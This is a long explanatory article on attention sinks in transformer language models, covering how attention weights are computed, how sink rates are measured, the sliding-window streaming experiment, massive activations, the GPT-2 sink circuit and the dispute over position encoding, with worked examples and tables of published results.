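# Attention sinks in transformers, and whether attention maps explain what a model does

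## What are attention maps and attention sinks?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of text, patches of an image or short stretches of audio. Large language models are transformers, as are many systems that recognise speech or classify images. Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes weights between 0 and 1 that determine how much that token takes from each of the others. The table of these weights is called an attention map. In most trained transformers, a few positions, called attention sinks, collect a large share of the weight from nearly every other token, whatever the input contains. Very often the only sink is the first token of the input.

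Some ways of saving memory break a language model if they don't account for its sinks. Sinks also matter for whether attention maps explain what a model does. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". People have since read attention maps as a record of what a model relied on. That reading is hard to apply to sinks, because a sink gets a large weight even though it is often a line break or a marker with no content of its own.

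### One attention head, step by step

A transformer is a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state, which had 512 entries in the 2017 model. Each layer contains several attention heads (eight in the 2017 model), which do the same kind of computation in parallel with different learned numbers.

A head first multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Each has 64 entries in the 2017 model. Roughly, the query represents what information is relevant to the token, the key is what other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value is the information the token passes on. These descriptions are only memory aids, because nothing in training forces the vectors to mean anything a person could name.

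Next the head scores each pair of tokens *i* and *j* by multiplying the query of *i* and the key of *j* entry by entry and adding up the products. This dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head then divides it by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of both vectors behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d*, so at *d* = 64 a typical score is around 8 in size, and dividing by √64 brings it back to around 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large scores would push the next function, softmax, into a region where its gradient is almost zero.

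Softmax turns the scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and the sum over *m* covers all the tokens that token *i* can attend to. The head's output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors. The same computation for all tokens at once is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values.

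The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's existing hidden state. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, the token comes through almost unchanged if the heads produce outputs close to zero. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the next layer begins.

Suppose a query can attend to four tokens, and the scaled scores are 4 for the first token and 0 for each of the other three. The exponential of 4 is 54.6 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the total is 57.6. The first token gets a weight of 54.6/57.6 = 0.948, and each of the others gets 1/57.6 = 0.017. A score difference of 4 therefore gives the first token about 55 times the weight of each other token.

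Now suppose that none of the available tokens is relevant. If all four scores are −10, softmax gives each token a weight of 0.25, the same as if all four were 0 or 10, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. The weights always sum to 1, so training can change how that total is distributed among the tokens but can't reduce it.

### Rows, columns and masks

Each row of an attention map corresponds to one query and shows how a total weight of 1 is divided among the tokens. Each column corresponds to one key and shows how much weight that token receives from each query. Column sums are not fixed, so a single column can hold nearly all the weight in the map.

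The kind of attention determines the map's shape and which of its entries can be nonzero. In two-way attention, every token can attend to every other token, before or after it. Encoders, the parts of a model that turn a whole input into vectors, usually work this way. In causal attention, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models need this restriction because they learn by predicting the next token, and they could simply copy it if they had access to it. Before softmax, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly 0 and the upper right half of the map is empty. Cross-attention connects two sequences. The queries come from a decoder, which writes the output token by token, and the keys and values come from the encoder. In a speech recogniser, the rows are then pieces of the transcript and the columns are frames of audio,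 so the map need not be square.

The following causal map extends the worked example. Every token scores 4 against token 1 and 0 against anything else within reach.

| Query | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

This map, drawn as an image with brighter cells for larger weights, is a bright vertical stripe on a dark background, which is the usual visual sign of a sink. The first token in a causal map can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every model, and that cell of the stripe is uninformative.

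A model produces one attention map per head for each input. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, produces 1,024 maps per input. That is too many to inspect by eye, so a claim that a model "has sinks" needs a numerical measure to support it.

### Measuring a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, supplied the measure that later papers took over. For a text of *T* tokens, they average the weight that position *j* receives from all the queries that can reach it:

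$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} A_{ij}$$

This gives one number per head. In the small map above, $\alpha_1$ is 0.974. A head counts as having a sink at *j* if $\alpha_j$ exceeds a threshold ε, and the sink rate of the model is the share of its heads that pass:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_j^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha_j^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

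where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of heads in each, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues set ε = 0.3 and *T* = 64. They concede that no principle picks out the best threshold. They preferred 0.3 because it was strict and still fairly insensitive to the length of the text, and they fixed the length because the sink rate tends to fall as texts grow. For scale, a causal head that spread its weight perfectly evenly over 64 tokens would give the first token an average of 0.074, so the threshold sits at about four times that level.

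On ordinary text, 99.02% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink at the first token by this measure, against 97.49% in Mistral 7B and 77.00% in the older GPT-2 XL. When Gu and colleagues fed the models tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the rates fell to 91.23%, 75.21% and 70.29%. Most heads still had a sink, so it can't depend much on what the text means. But when one token was repeated 64 times, the rate in the Mistral and Llama models dropped to zero. The sink token normally stands out because it carries massive activations (hidden-state entries hundreds or thousands of times the typical size), and with a repeated token every position carries them.

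A sink rate is hard to interpret without its threshold. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to Llama 3.1 8B with ε = 0.8 and got 45.97%. This is consistent with the 99% for a closely related model, since many heads give the first token more than 0.3 but less than 0.8 of their weight.

Newer architectures make the measure harder to use in other ways. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) kept ε = 0.3 but looked for the first layer at which at least half of the heads pass it. They repeated the count under 24 combinations of settings, with ε between 0.2 and 0.5. The median layer was 4 every time in Qwen2.5 but varied between 6 and 11 in GLM-Z1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS needs separate treatment because it alternates layers of full causal attention with layers that attend only to recent tokens. In those layers, the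 first token gets zero weight by design once it is out of range, so the zero is not evidence that the sink has gone. In Qwen3.6, sinks often did not persist from one full-attention layer to the next. On inputs of 256 tokens, 27 of 50 prompts passed the test at some layer, and only 5 of those 27 still passed at the next layer with full attention.

Other papers define sinks differently. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add up the weight each token receives and call the token a sink if its total exceeds τ times the average total, with τ as high as 1,000. Because every row sums to 1, the average total is 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of rows. A τ of 1,000 therefore can't identify any sinks in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Su and colleagues also require that a sink token carry little information. *A Unifying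 View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which deals with image models and two-way attention, drops that requirement and defines a sink only by the weight it attracts, with no assumption about mechanism. This seems the better choice, because an attention map shows only weights, and it takes experiments to determine whether a particular sink carries information.

### The sliding-window experiment

Researchers noticed attention sinks years before the term existed. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that GPT-2 small directed 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and that some heads directed more than 97% to it. They called this "null attention", judged it uninformative and excluded it from their analysis. Vig's *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) presented a tool for browsing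 attention maps and suggested adding a dedicated null position to receive this attention, which would at least separate it from real attention to the first word. Other researchers saw a similar pattern in BERT, a text encoder whose heads often focused on the separator token between sentences.

The current term, "attention sink", dates from 2023 and came out of an engineering problem. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with every token. An obvious way to limit it is a sliding window, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, tried this and found that models broke down as soon as the first tokens left the window. He writes in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* that the attention maps reminded him of graph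 theory, where a sink is a node with incoming connections and no outgoing ones.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured the damage using perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. They ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with a window of 1,024 tokens, and perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens permanently, along with the 1,020 most recent, perplexity fell to 5.40 with the same memory use.

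The worked example shows how one missing token can do this. With the first token present, the other three each receive an attention weight of 0.017. Without it, softmax raises their weights to 0.333 each, about nineteen times as much. The head now adds a full-strength mixture of tokens that previously had almost no weight, and this happens in most heads of most layers at once.

Did the model need the content of those first tokens, or just something in their place? Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original text. What mattered was mostly the position. They also varied the number of tokens kept, with the total window held at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models:

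| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

The usual account, that models produce gibberish without their first tokens, fits the figures for Llama-2 and MPT. Pythia and Falcon got clearly worse but did not collapse. Xiao and colleagues concluded that one or two first tokens are not enough for full recovery, but in this table that is true only of Llama-2-7B. The other three models recovered with one.

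Keeping the first four tokens let models run stably over 4 million tokens of text. When Xiao and colleagues fed Llama-2-7B-Chat a long stream of multiple-choice science questions, it answered 71.34% correctly with this method and 3.58% with the plain window. It answered 71.25% correctly when given each question separately. Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA had built the method into their software by January 2024.

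Keeping the sink tokens holds the arithmetic of attention in its normal range, but it does not bring back what the window has discarded, so the facts of a problem must still be in the window for the model to use them. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tested a 64-token window, made up of the first four tokens and the 60 most recent, on a range of models. Average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed at 99.0% of the originals. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require a written solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 75.6% to 0.0%, and a window of 512 raised its score to only 41.7%.

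Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax. Because the weights must sum to 1, weight that isn't useful elsewhere ends up on tokens that every later token can attend to. The argument is plausible, but the window experiment did not test it. The experiment showed that a trained model depends on its first positions, but not why training produces that dependence. This leaves one set of questions about how sinks form, where they occur, what they are for and whether a model can do without them. Another question is what the rest of an attention map shows if its largest weights can reveal so little about the input. Researchers were already disputing whether attention weights explain a model's output when Vig and Belinkov set aside more than half of GPT-2's attention as uninformative.

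## How does a trained model produce a sink?

In the worked example, every query scored 4 against the first token's key and 0 against every other key. A real model has to produce a gap like that for almost any text, and in hundreds of heads. In most of the language models researchers have analysed, the gap comes from massive activations, which are a few enormous entries that an early feed-forward network produces in the first token's hidden state. Normalisation then turns that hidden state into nearly the same vector for every text, and most queries score high against the resulting key.

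### How the first token comes to stand out

In a causal model the first token can attend only to itself, so each head returns its value unchanged. Every later token receives a weighted average of several values, and averaging cancels part of what distinguishes them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimated the size of this effect with a simplified model. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and make the same angle with one common direction, and call the cosine of that angle α. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to value *i*, the expected squared length of its attention output *c* is

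$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token has a single weight of 1, so its output has length 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 values, the sum of the squared weights is 1/64, and with α = 0.5 the length drops to about 0.51. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 for the first token after the first layer's attention, and 0.59 for a token 64 places later. The difference is modest, so a later step has to enlarge it.

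Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether an attention output far from the average is enough to make a token a sink. When they changed the mask of Llama-2-7B so that the eleventh token could attend only to itself, that token became a new sink. It also became a sink when they left the mask alone and stretched its attention output away from the average value vector. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, which counts against Peng and colleagues' description of length as the signal. The signal seems to be how far the output lies from the typical one.

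The enlargement happens in a feed-forward network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the largest hidden-state entries through several Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early networks create them. In Llama 2 7B it is the network in the second of 32 layers. Networks of this type multiply two transformed copies of their input together, entry by entry, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the entries that become massive, the output is roughly

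$$\mathrm{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where *h* is the normalised hidden state, *s* is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large number. The massive entries all share nearly the same *s*. A token that lines up with *s* therefore gets all of them at once and in fixed proportions, and other tokens get almost nothing. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues traced much of this to one neuron, number 7890, whose outgoing weights are close to zero except for a few entries of the hidden state.

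The first token lines up with *s* because its attention output is always the same linear function of its own hidden state, and training can adjust that function to point almost any first token towards *s*. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary token in first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens acquired massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The residual connection preserves the massive entries because later layers typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the stack, another feed-forward network cancels them by adding the same entries with the opposite sign.

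### From a huge hidden state to a fixed key

Large entries don't by themselves make a large key. Before each attention layer, these models normalise every hidden state to a standard size, usually with RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where *d* is the number of entries. (In practice, the model also multiplies each entry by a learned scale factor.) Take a hidden state with 4,096 entries, all around 1 in size. Normalisation leaves it roughly as it was. Now set one entry to 1,000. The normalised vector has about 64 in that place and about 0.06 everywhere else. Whatever the other entries encoded about the token has shrunk to a sixteenth of its former size, and the vector points almost exactly along one axis.

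The hidden states of different sink tokens therefore become nearly identical after normalisation, with cosine similarities close to 1 in Llama 2 7B. Multiplying such a vector by a head's key matrix in effect selects one or two rows of the matrix, so the sink's key is almost the same for every text and works like a constant bias in the head, set during training. The sink's attention score still depends on the query, but hardly at all on which token is there.

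In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues split this score into three factors: the length of the query, the length of the key and the cosine of the angle between them. From about the second layer on, the first token's hidden state was far larger than those of other tokens, but its keys were shorter than average. The product of the lengths was small, so the large score came from the cosine. The first token's values were also much shorter than average, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on that token adds little to the attending token's hidden state.

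A fixed key produces a sink only in heads whose queries point towards it. Li and colleagues compared the sink's key in Llama-2-7B with the main direction in which each head's query matrix stretches its inputs. Where the two aligned well, nearly every token's query had a positive score with the sink's key. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and inferred that heads also need enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. In their models, 4.1% of heads had a sink when keys had 8 dimensions, and 46.0% did when keys had 128.

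If the first token's key acts as a bias, a model with an explicit bias should not form a sink there. Gu and colleagues tested this by training small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had an extra trainable key that belonged to no token and was paired with a value fixed at zero. Without the extra key, 18.18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With it, that sink disappeared, 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and the model predicted text just as well. Adding an extra value without a key left the sink on the first token.

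They then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value. When that value was small, the sink stayed on the extra key. When the value had length 20, only 1.51% of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 25.88% used the first token instead. This is good evidence that a small value helps make a position a sink. Training puts the sink on a position that can take a lot of weight without adding much to the output.

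### When sinks appear in training

A newly initialised model has no sinks. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, at about a million tokens per step, and became more common for the rest of the 20,000 steps. A lower learning rate delayed them and left fewer at the end. Models trained repeatedly on the same small body of text did not develop them. Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. Raising it from the usual setting of 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 18.18% to 41.08%. At 5.0, the share fell to 0.01%, and the model hardly learned to predict text.

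Sinks can take much longer to form in larger models. Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, a common amount for that size, and sinks were still forming. At that point, 36.33% of heads had a sink in models trained with a BOS token, a special token that marks the beginning of a sequence, at the start of their texts, compared with 10.34% in models trained without one. After 100 billion tokens the figures were close, at 76.58% with a BOS token and 79.89% without.

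Peng and colleagues explain the delay by what the first position has to predict. After a BOS token, the best prediction is the same for every text, because it depends only on how often each word begins a text. Without a BOS token, the first position holds an ordinary word and has to predict what follows it, which pulls its hidden state in a different direction for every text. This explanation fits the figures, but Peng and colleagues did not test it separately.

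### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has two components that Llama lacks. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so the first token carries an explicit label. Its queries also contain a learned constant vector, the query bias. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, showed how the 124-million-parameter version makes a sink out of these. Leaving out the division by √*d*, the score of token *i* against token *j* is

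$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K + b_K)$$

where *x* is a hidden state, the *W* are the query and key matrices and the *b* are the biases. Multiplied out, this contains the term $b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$, which doesn't depend on *i* at all. If the term is large for the first token, it raises that token's score for every query and produces the bright vertical stripe in the attention map.

The dot product of the query bias and the first position's key is large because of how the first layer's feed-forward network transforms the first position vector. The network produces a vector with extreme values in entries 138, 378 and 447 of the hidden state. The key matrices and query biases of later layers combine to give unusually large numbers in those same entries. Only the first position has a processed position signal whose key points in the same direction as the query bias.

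Ran-Milo and colleagues checked each step by changing GPT-2 while it processed 300 short passages of English, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first token | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100.0% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
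| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip every feed-forward network | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme entries | 0.367 | 65.2% |
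| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The sink depends almost entirely on the first token's position, whichever token it is. The two swaps also show that later layers use the version of the signal that the first feed-forward network produces, since exchanging the raw vectors at that point has no effect. The evidence for the rest of the circuit is weaker. Nearly half of the sink remains without any query bias, and about two thirds remains when the keys are computed without the three extreme entries. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute, but did not identify them.

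Llama reaches a similar state differently. It encodes position by rotating queries and keys and adds no position vector to the hidden state, so the feed-forward network has no such vector to amplify. The first token differs from the others because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, which leaves its attention output unmixed with other tokens. The remaining steps are similar in both accounts. An early feed-forward network produces a few extreme entries in the first token's hidden state, and later key matrices turn them into a key that matches most queries.

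### What differs between models

No single part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary for a sink. Llama has no query bias, yet almost all of its heads have sinks. Gu and colleagues trained a small model with no position encoding, and 20.35% of its heads had a sink, slightly more than in their standard model. Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward network in a 7-billion-parameter model with more attention layers, and the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 73.9%. In the modified model, the large entries built up gradually over many layers.

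Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits, and that a fix aimed at one component may fail because training can rebuild the sink from others. This is clearly right at the level of individual parameters, but it is less certain how fundamental the difference is. They note that a constant feature in the hidden states could replace a missing query bias, and the queries in Llama-2-7B that share a main direction seem to be an example. They also studied only an already trained GPT-2 and did not retrain it with a component removed. In the models compared so far, many heads have a key that nearly all queries match, whatever the text, but the source of that key differs between models.

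The feed-forward network that creates the massive activations is also at different depths in different models, in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B and layer 7 of Qwen3 8B. The role of the BOS token varies too. When Peng and colleagues removed it from the input of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%. Outside the first two layers, the share barely changed (95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it), so those two layers are evidently enough for the model to single out whatever token comes first. In Mistral 7B, removing the BOS token cut the share from 87.45% to 1.87%, so the sink in that model depends on the token's embedding. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral never learned to single out the first position because it trained with a sliding window, and the first token soon falls outside the window. They did not train a pair of models to check this.

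### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Massive activations and sinks usually occur on the same tokens, but this doesn't show whether one produces the other. The most direct test is to remove the massive activations from a trained model. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in LLaMA-3.2-1B by changing a single number, entry 894 of the first token's input to the network that creates the massive activations. Making this number negative enough removed them and reduced the first token's average share of attention in the next layer from about 0.89 to 0.46.

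In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Hengyu Li (2026) held the three largest entries at ordinary values throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while doing the same to three random entries changed nothing. The sink survived in GPT-2, where its share of attention went from 0.547 to 0.550, and in Pythia-410m, where it went from 0.640 to 0.713. The test used only eight texts, and the intervention badly damaged the predictions of all three models.

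The result for GPT-2 is puzzling, because Ran-Milo and colleagues found that these same three entries matter. When they zeroed the key weights that read those entries, a third of the sink disappeared. Normalisation may explain the difference. Removing an extreme entry from the hidden state makes all the others larger after normalisation, which strengthens whatever else marks the first token. Zeroing the key weights doesn't have this side effect. No experiment has yet compared the two methods directly.

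Edits to a finished model show what that model relies on. They can't show whether a model trained differently would have needed massive activations at all. Sun and colleagues took up this question by training variants of their 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each:

| Variant | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
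| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

With extra normalisation, the largest activation fell by a factor of seven and sinks were about as common as before. The model with the bounded function had more sinks than the standard one, even though that function squashes each entry separately, so one huge entry can't shrink the rest. The last variant had activations ten times the standard size and few sinks. Massive activations are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks. Consistent with this, the models that Gu and colleagues trained with an extra key had sinks on that key and no massive activations. Llama and similar models happen to produce sinks through massive activations, and the experiments on Llama-3-8B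 show how heavily a finished model can depend on them.

Sinks may also help to create massive activations during training. A token that many later tokens attend to collects gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, from all of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that weakened these gradients where they pass through the values. Massive activations shrank while sinks persisted, as one would expect if concentrated gradients help to create massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a learned gate on each head's output weakens the same gradients and also reduces massive activations in Pythia-410M. But the gate also made attention less concentrated, so this result doesn't show whether the reduction came from the weaker gradients or the less concentrated attention.

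Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that models need massive activations. He initially suspected that they arise because the hidden state has to serve as both working memory and the final answer. To test this, he built models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a scratch channel that layers can overwrite and a protected channel that they can only add to. The models read their predictions from the protected channel, and massive activations still appeared there. In the larger model, they were 3.36 times as large on the first token as on the average token. A penalty on writing to the protected channel raised this ratio to 4.69.

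Vemula takes this as a sign that the model rebuilds a feature it relies on. But the outlier may have been carried over from the scratch channel with everything else, because the protected channel gets its contents from there through a map that starts training as a plain copy, and the outlier sat on the same entry in both. Attention also still read mainly from the scratch channel, where the usual reasons for a massive activation applied. In the standard model of the same size, the outlier was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it is a doubtful proxy for the massive activations of large models. Vemula trained each version only once and did not report how many heads had sinks.

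If massive activations produce the sink, they should appear in an earlier layer or the same one. In Hengyu Li's measurements, they appeared two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. Yang and Song found an exception in Qwen3, where activations jumped to extreme values at layer 6 for all 50 prompts. For 40 prompts the sink formed at layer 7, but for the other 10 at least half of the heads already had a sink at layer 3.

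Yang and Song looked for a broader change in the hidden states that might come before the sink. At each layer, they arranged the hidden states of all tokens in a table, subtracted the average token and computed the table's singular values, which measure how much the tokens vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They compared prompts only within the same model and layer, so that depth alone could not explain the predictions. Singular values helped predict which prompts would form a sink within the next two or three layers, even after accounting for current attention. The advantage disappeared at four layers, and on 372 new Qwen3 prompts the improvement at two layers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

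One experiment tested for cause and effect by changing only the singular values, after a layer had finished computing its attention, and comparing the outcome with random changes of the same size. The edits altered sinks in later layers slightly more than random changes did. They slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them only in GPT-OSS, although the direction of each edit was estimated from prompts close to forming a sink and might be expected to bring one on.

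## Why does the sink fall on the first token in some models and elsewhere in others?

Under causal attention, the first token is the only one that all other tokens can attend to. It is also the only one that can't attend to any other token, so no attention layer mixes another token's values into its hidden state. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) treats a transformer as a graph in which attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so information flows from the first token to all the others and never back.

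A good candidate for a sink is a token that most queries can attend to and that the model can recognise in any text. The first condition rules out tokens near the end of a text, which few queries can attend to, but it hardly favours the first token over the second. In a text of 64 tokens, 64 queries can attend to the first and 63 to the second. The second condition separates them more clearly, because the first token's attention output contains nothing from other tokens and so stands out, as described above. The first token normally meets both conditions, but researchers have changed the training or the input so that another token meets them as well or better.

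### Moving the sink by changing the training

Gu and colleagues moved the sink in their 60-million-parameter models by changing only the training data. Normally, 18.18% of heads had a sink on the first token. When they replaced the first token of every training sequence with one drawn at random from the vocabulary, the share rose to 27.03%. When they randomised only the second token, the sink stayed on the first, with a share of 20.99%. When they randomised both, the sink moved to the second token, where 14.08% of heads had one, compared with 1.98% on the first. They don't explain why it moved there. With even more random tokens, sinks tended to disappear.

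The effect was stronger when Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training sequence. The sink then always formed on that token instead of the first. This makes sense if a sink needs a key that is the same for every text. A token that never changes has the same embedding each time, so it is easier for the model to give it a constant key.

The training objective can also change where the sink falls. In prefix language modelling, the model is given the first few tokens and learns to predict only the rest. With a five-token prefix, the sink still fell on a single token, but it could be any of the five.

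Gu and colleagues also trained models with a sliding window, where the earliest token a query can attend to is not always the first token in the text. When the window included the first token, the sink was there. When it didn't, the oldest token in the window typically did not become a sink. That token had already attended to tokens before it, so its hidden state mixed in information from them, as other later tokens' hidden states do. Small windows prevented sinks from forming at all.

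Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, trained models with a fixed mask token at one chosen position in every sequence. The mask token took over the sink when it was at position 2, but the first token kept the sink when the mask token was at about position 16 or later. They did not test why, but a likely reason is that tokens 2 to 15 can't attend to position 16. Those tokens would need a sink elsewhere, and once the model has learned to make one out of the first token, later tokens can use it as well. The result of Sun and colleagues described above fits this explanation, since their models had far fewer sinks when the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096.

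The limit does not apply to every token. In one experiment, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* replaced one token in a text with the end-of-sequence token, which marks the boundary between documents. Without this token, the first position was the strongest sink in 58.3% of cases. An inserted end-of-sequence token was the strongest in 87.8% of cases a quarter of the way through the text, 91.1% at the halfway point and 95.3% at three quarters.

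Two things probably explain why the results for the end-of-sequence token differ from those for the mask token. Documents end at varying places in training sequences, so a model can learn to treat the end-of-sequence token as a sink only by recognising the token itself, whereas Fu and colleagues' mask token always stood in the same place. The end-of-sequence experiment also divided each token's total weight by the number of queries that could reach it, so late tokens were not at a disadvantage.

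### The dispute over position encoding

Most recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. If positions are counted from 0, the first token's query and key are not rotated. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) argues that this gives the first token's key an advantage, which the model learns to use during training.

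The argument is part of a broader theory in which Ruscio and colleagues see sinks as reference frames, fixed points that let a model place the vectors of all other tokens in a common coordinate system. They distinguish three kinds and link each to a position encoding. Models with standard rotary encoding, such as Llama, have a centralised frame with one sink at the beginning. Models whose encoding rotates vectors more slowly, among which they count Qwen2.5 and Phi-2, have a distributed frame with several weaker sinks. Encoders that add a learned position vector to each embedding, such as BERT, have a bidirectional frame with sinks at both ends.

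The claim about the unrotated token has a mathematical problem. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position *i*, the score before scaling is

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\,k_j)$$

so it depends only on the distance between the two tokens. If the count started at 100, the first token would have a large rotation and every score would be the same as before. The lack of rotation therefore can't favour the first token. The speed of rotation could still matter, because it determines how the score between a given query and key changes with distance.

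Ruscio and colleagues support their theory by comparing existing models. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found 120 heads that specialised in one token, always the first. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found only 7, and the favoured token was a comma 65.4% of the time. But these models differ in much more than rotation speed. Llama puts a BOS token before every text and Qwen does not, as Peng and colleagues note, so a Qwen text begins with an ordinary word. The frames also differ less than their names suggest, since the average number of reference tokens was 1.00 in Llama and 1.23 in Qwen. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) covers 11 model families with a wide range of rotation speeds and confirms that several tokens can be sinks in one model, but the families also differ in other ways, so it has the same weakness as a test of the encoding.

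Gu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by training the same small model with six position schemes. Rotary encoding gave the lowest share of heads with a first-token sink, slightly lower than in the model with no encoding described above. The share was 20.78% with ALiBi (a fixed penalty that grows with distance) and between 32% and 36% with the other three schemes. First-token sinks therefore don't require rotary encoding. The experiment doesn't show whether slower rotation spreads sinks over several tokens, because they didn't vary the rotation speed. Testing that would require two models that differ only in rotation speed.

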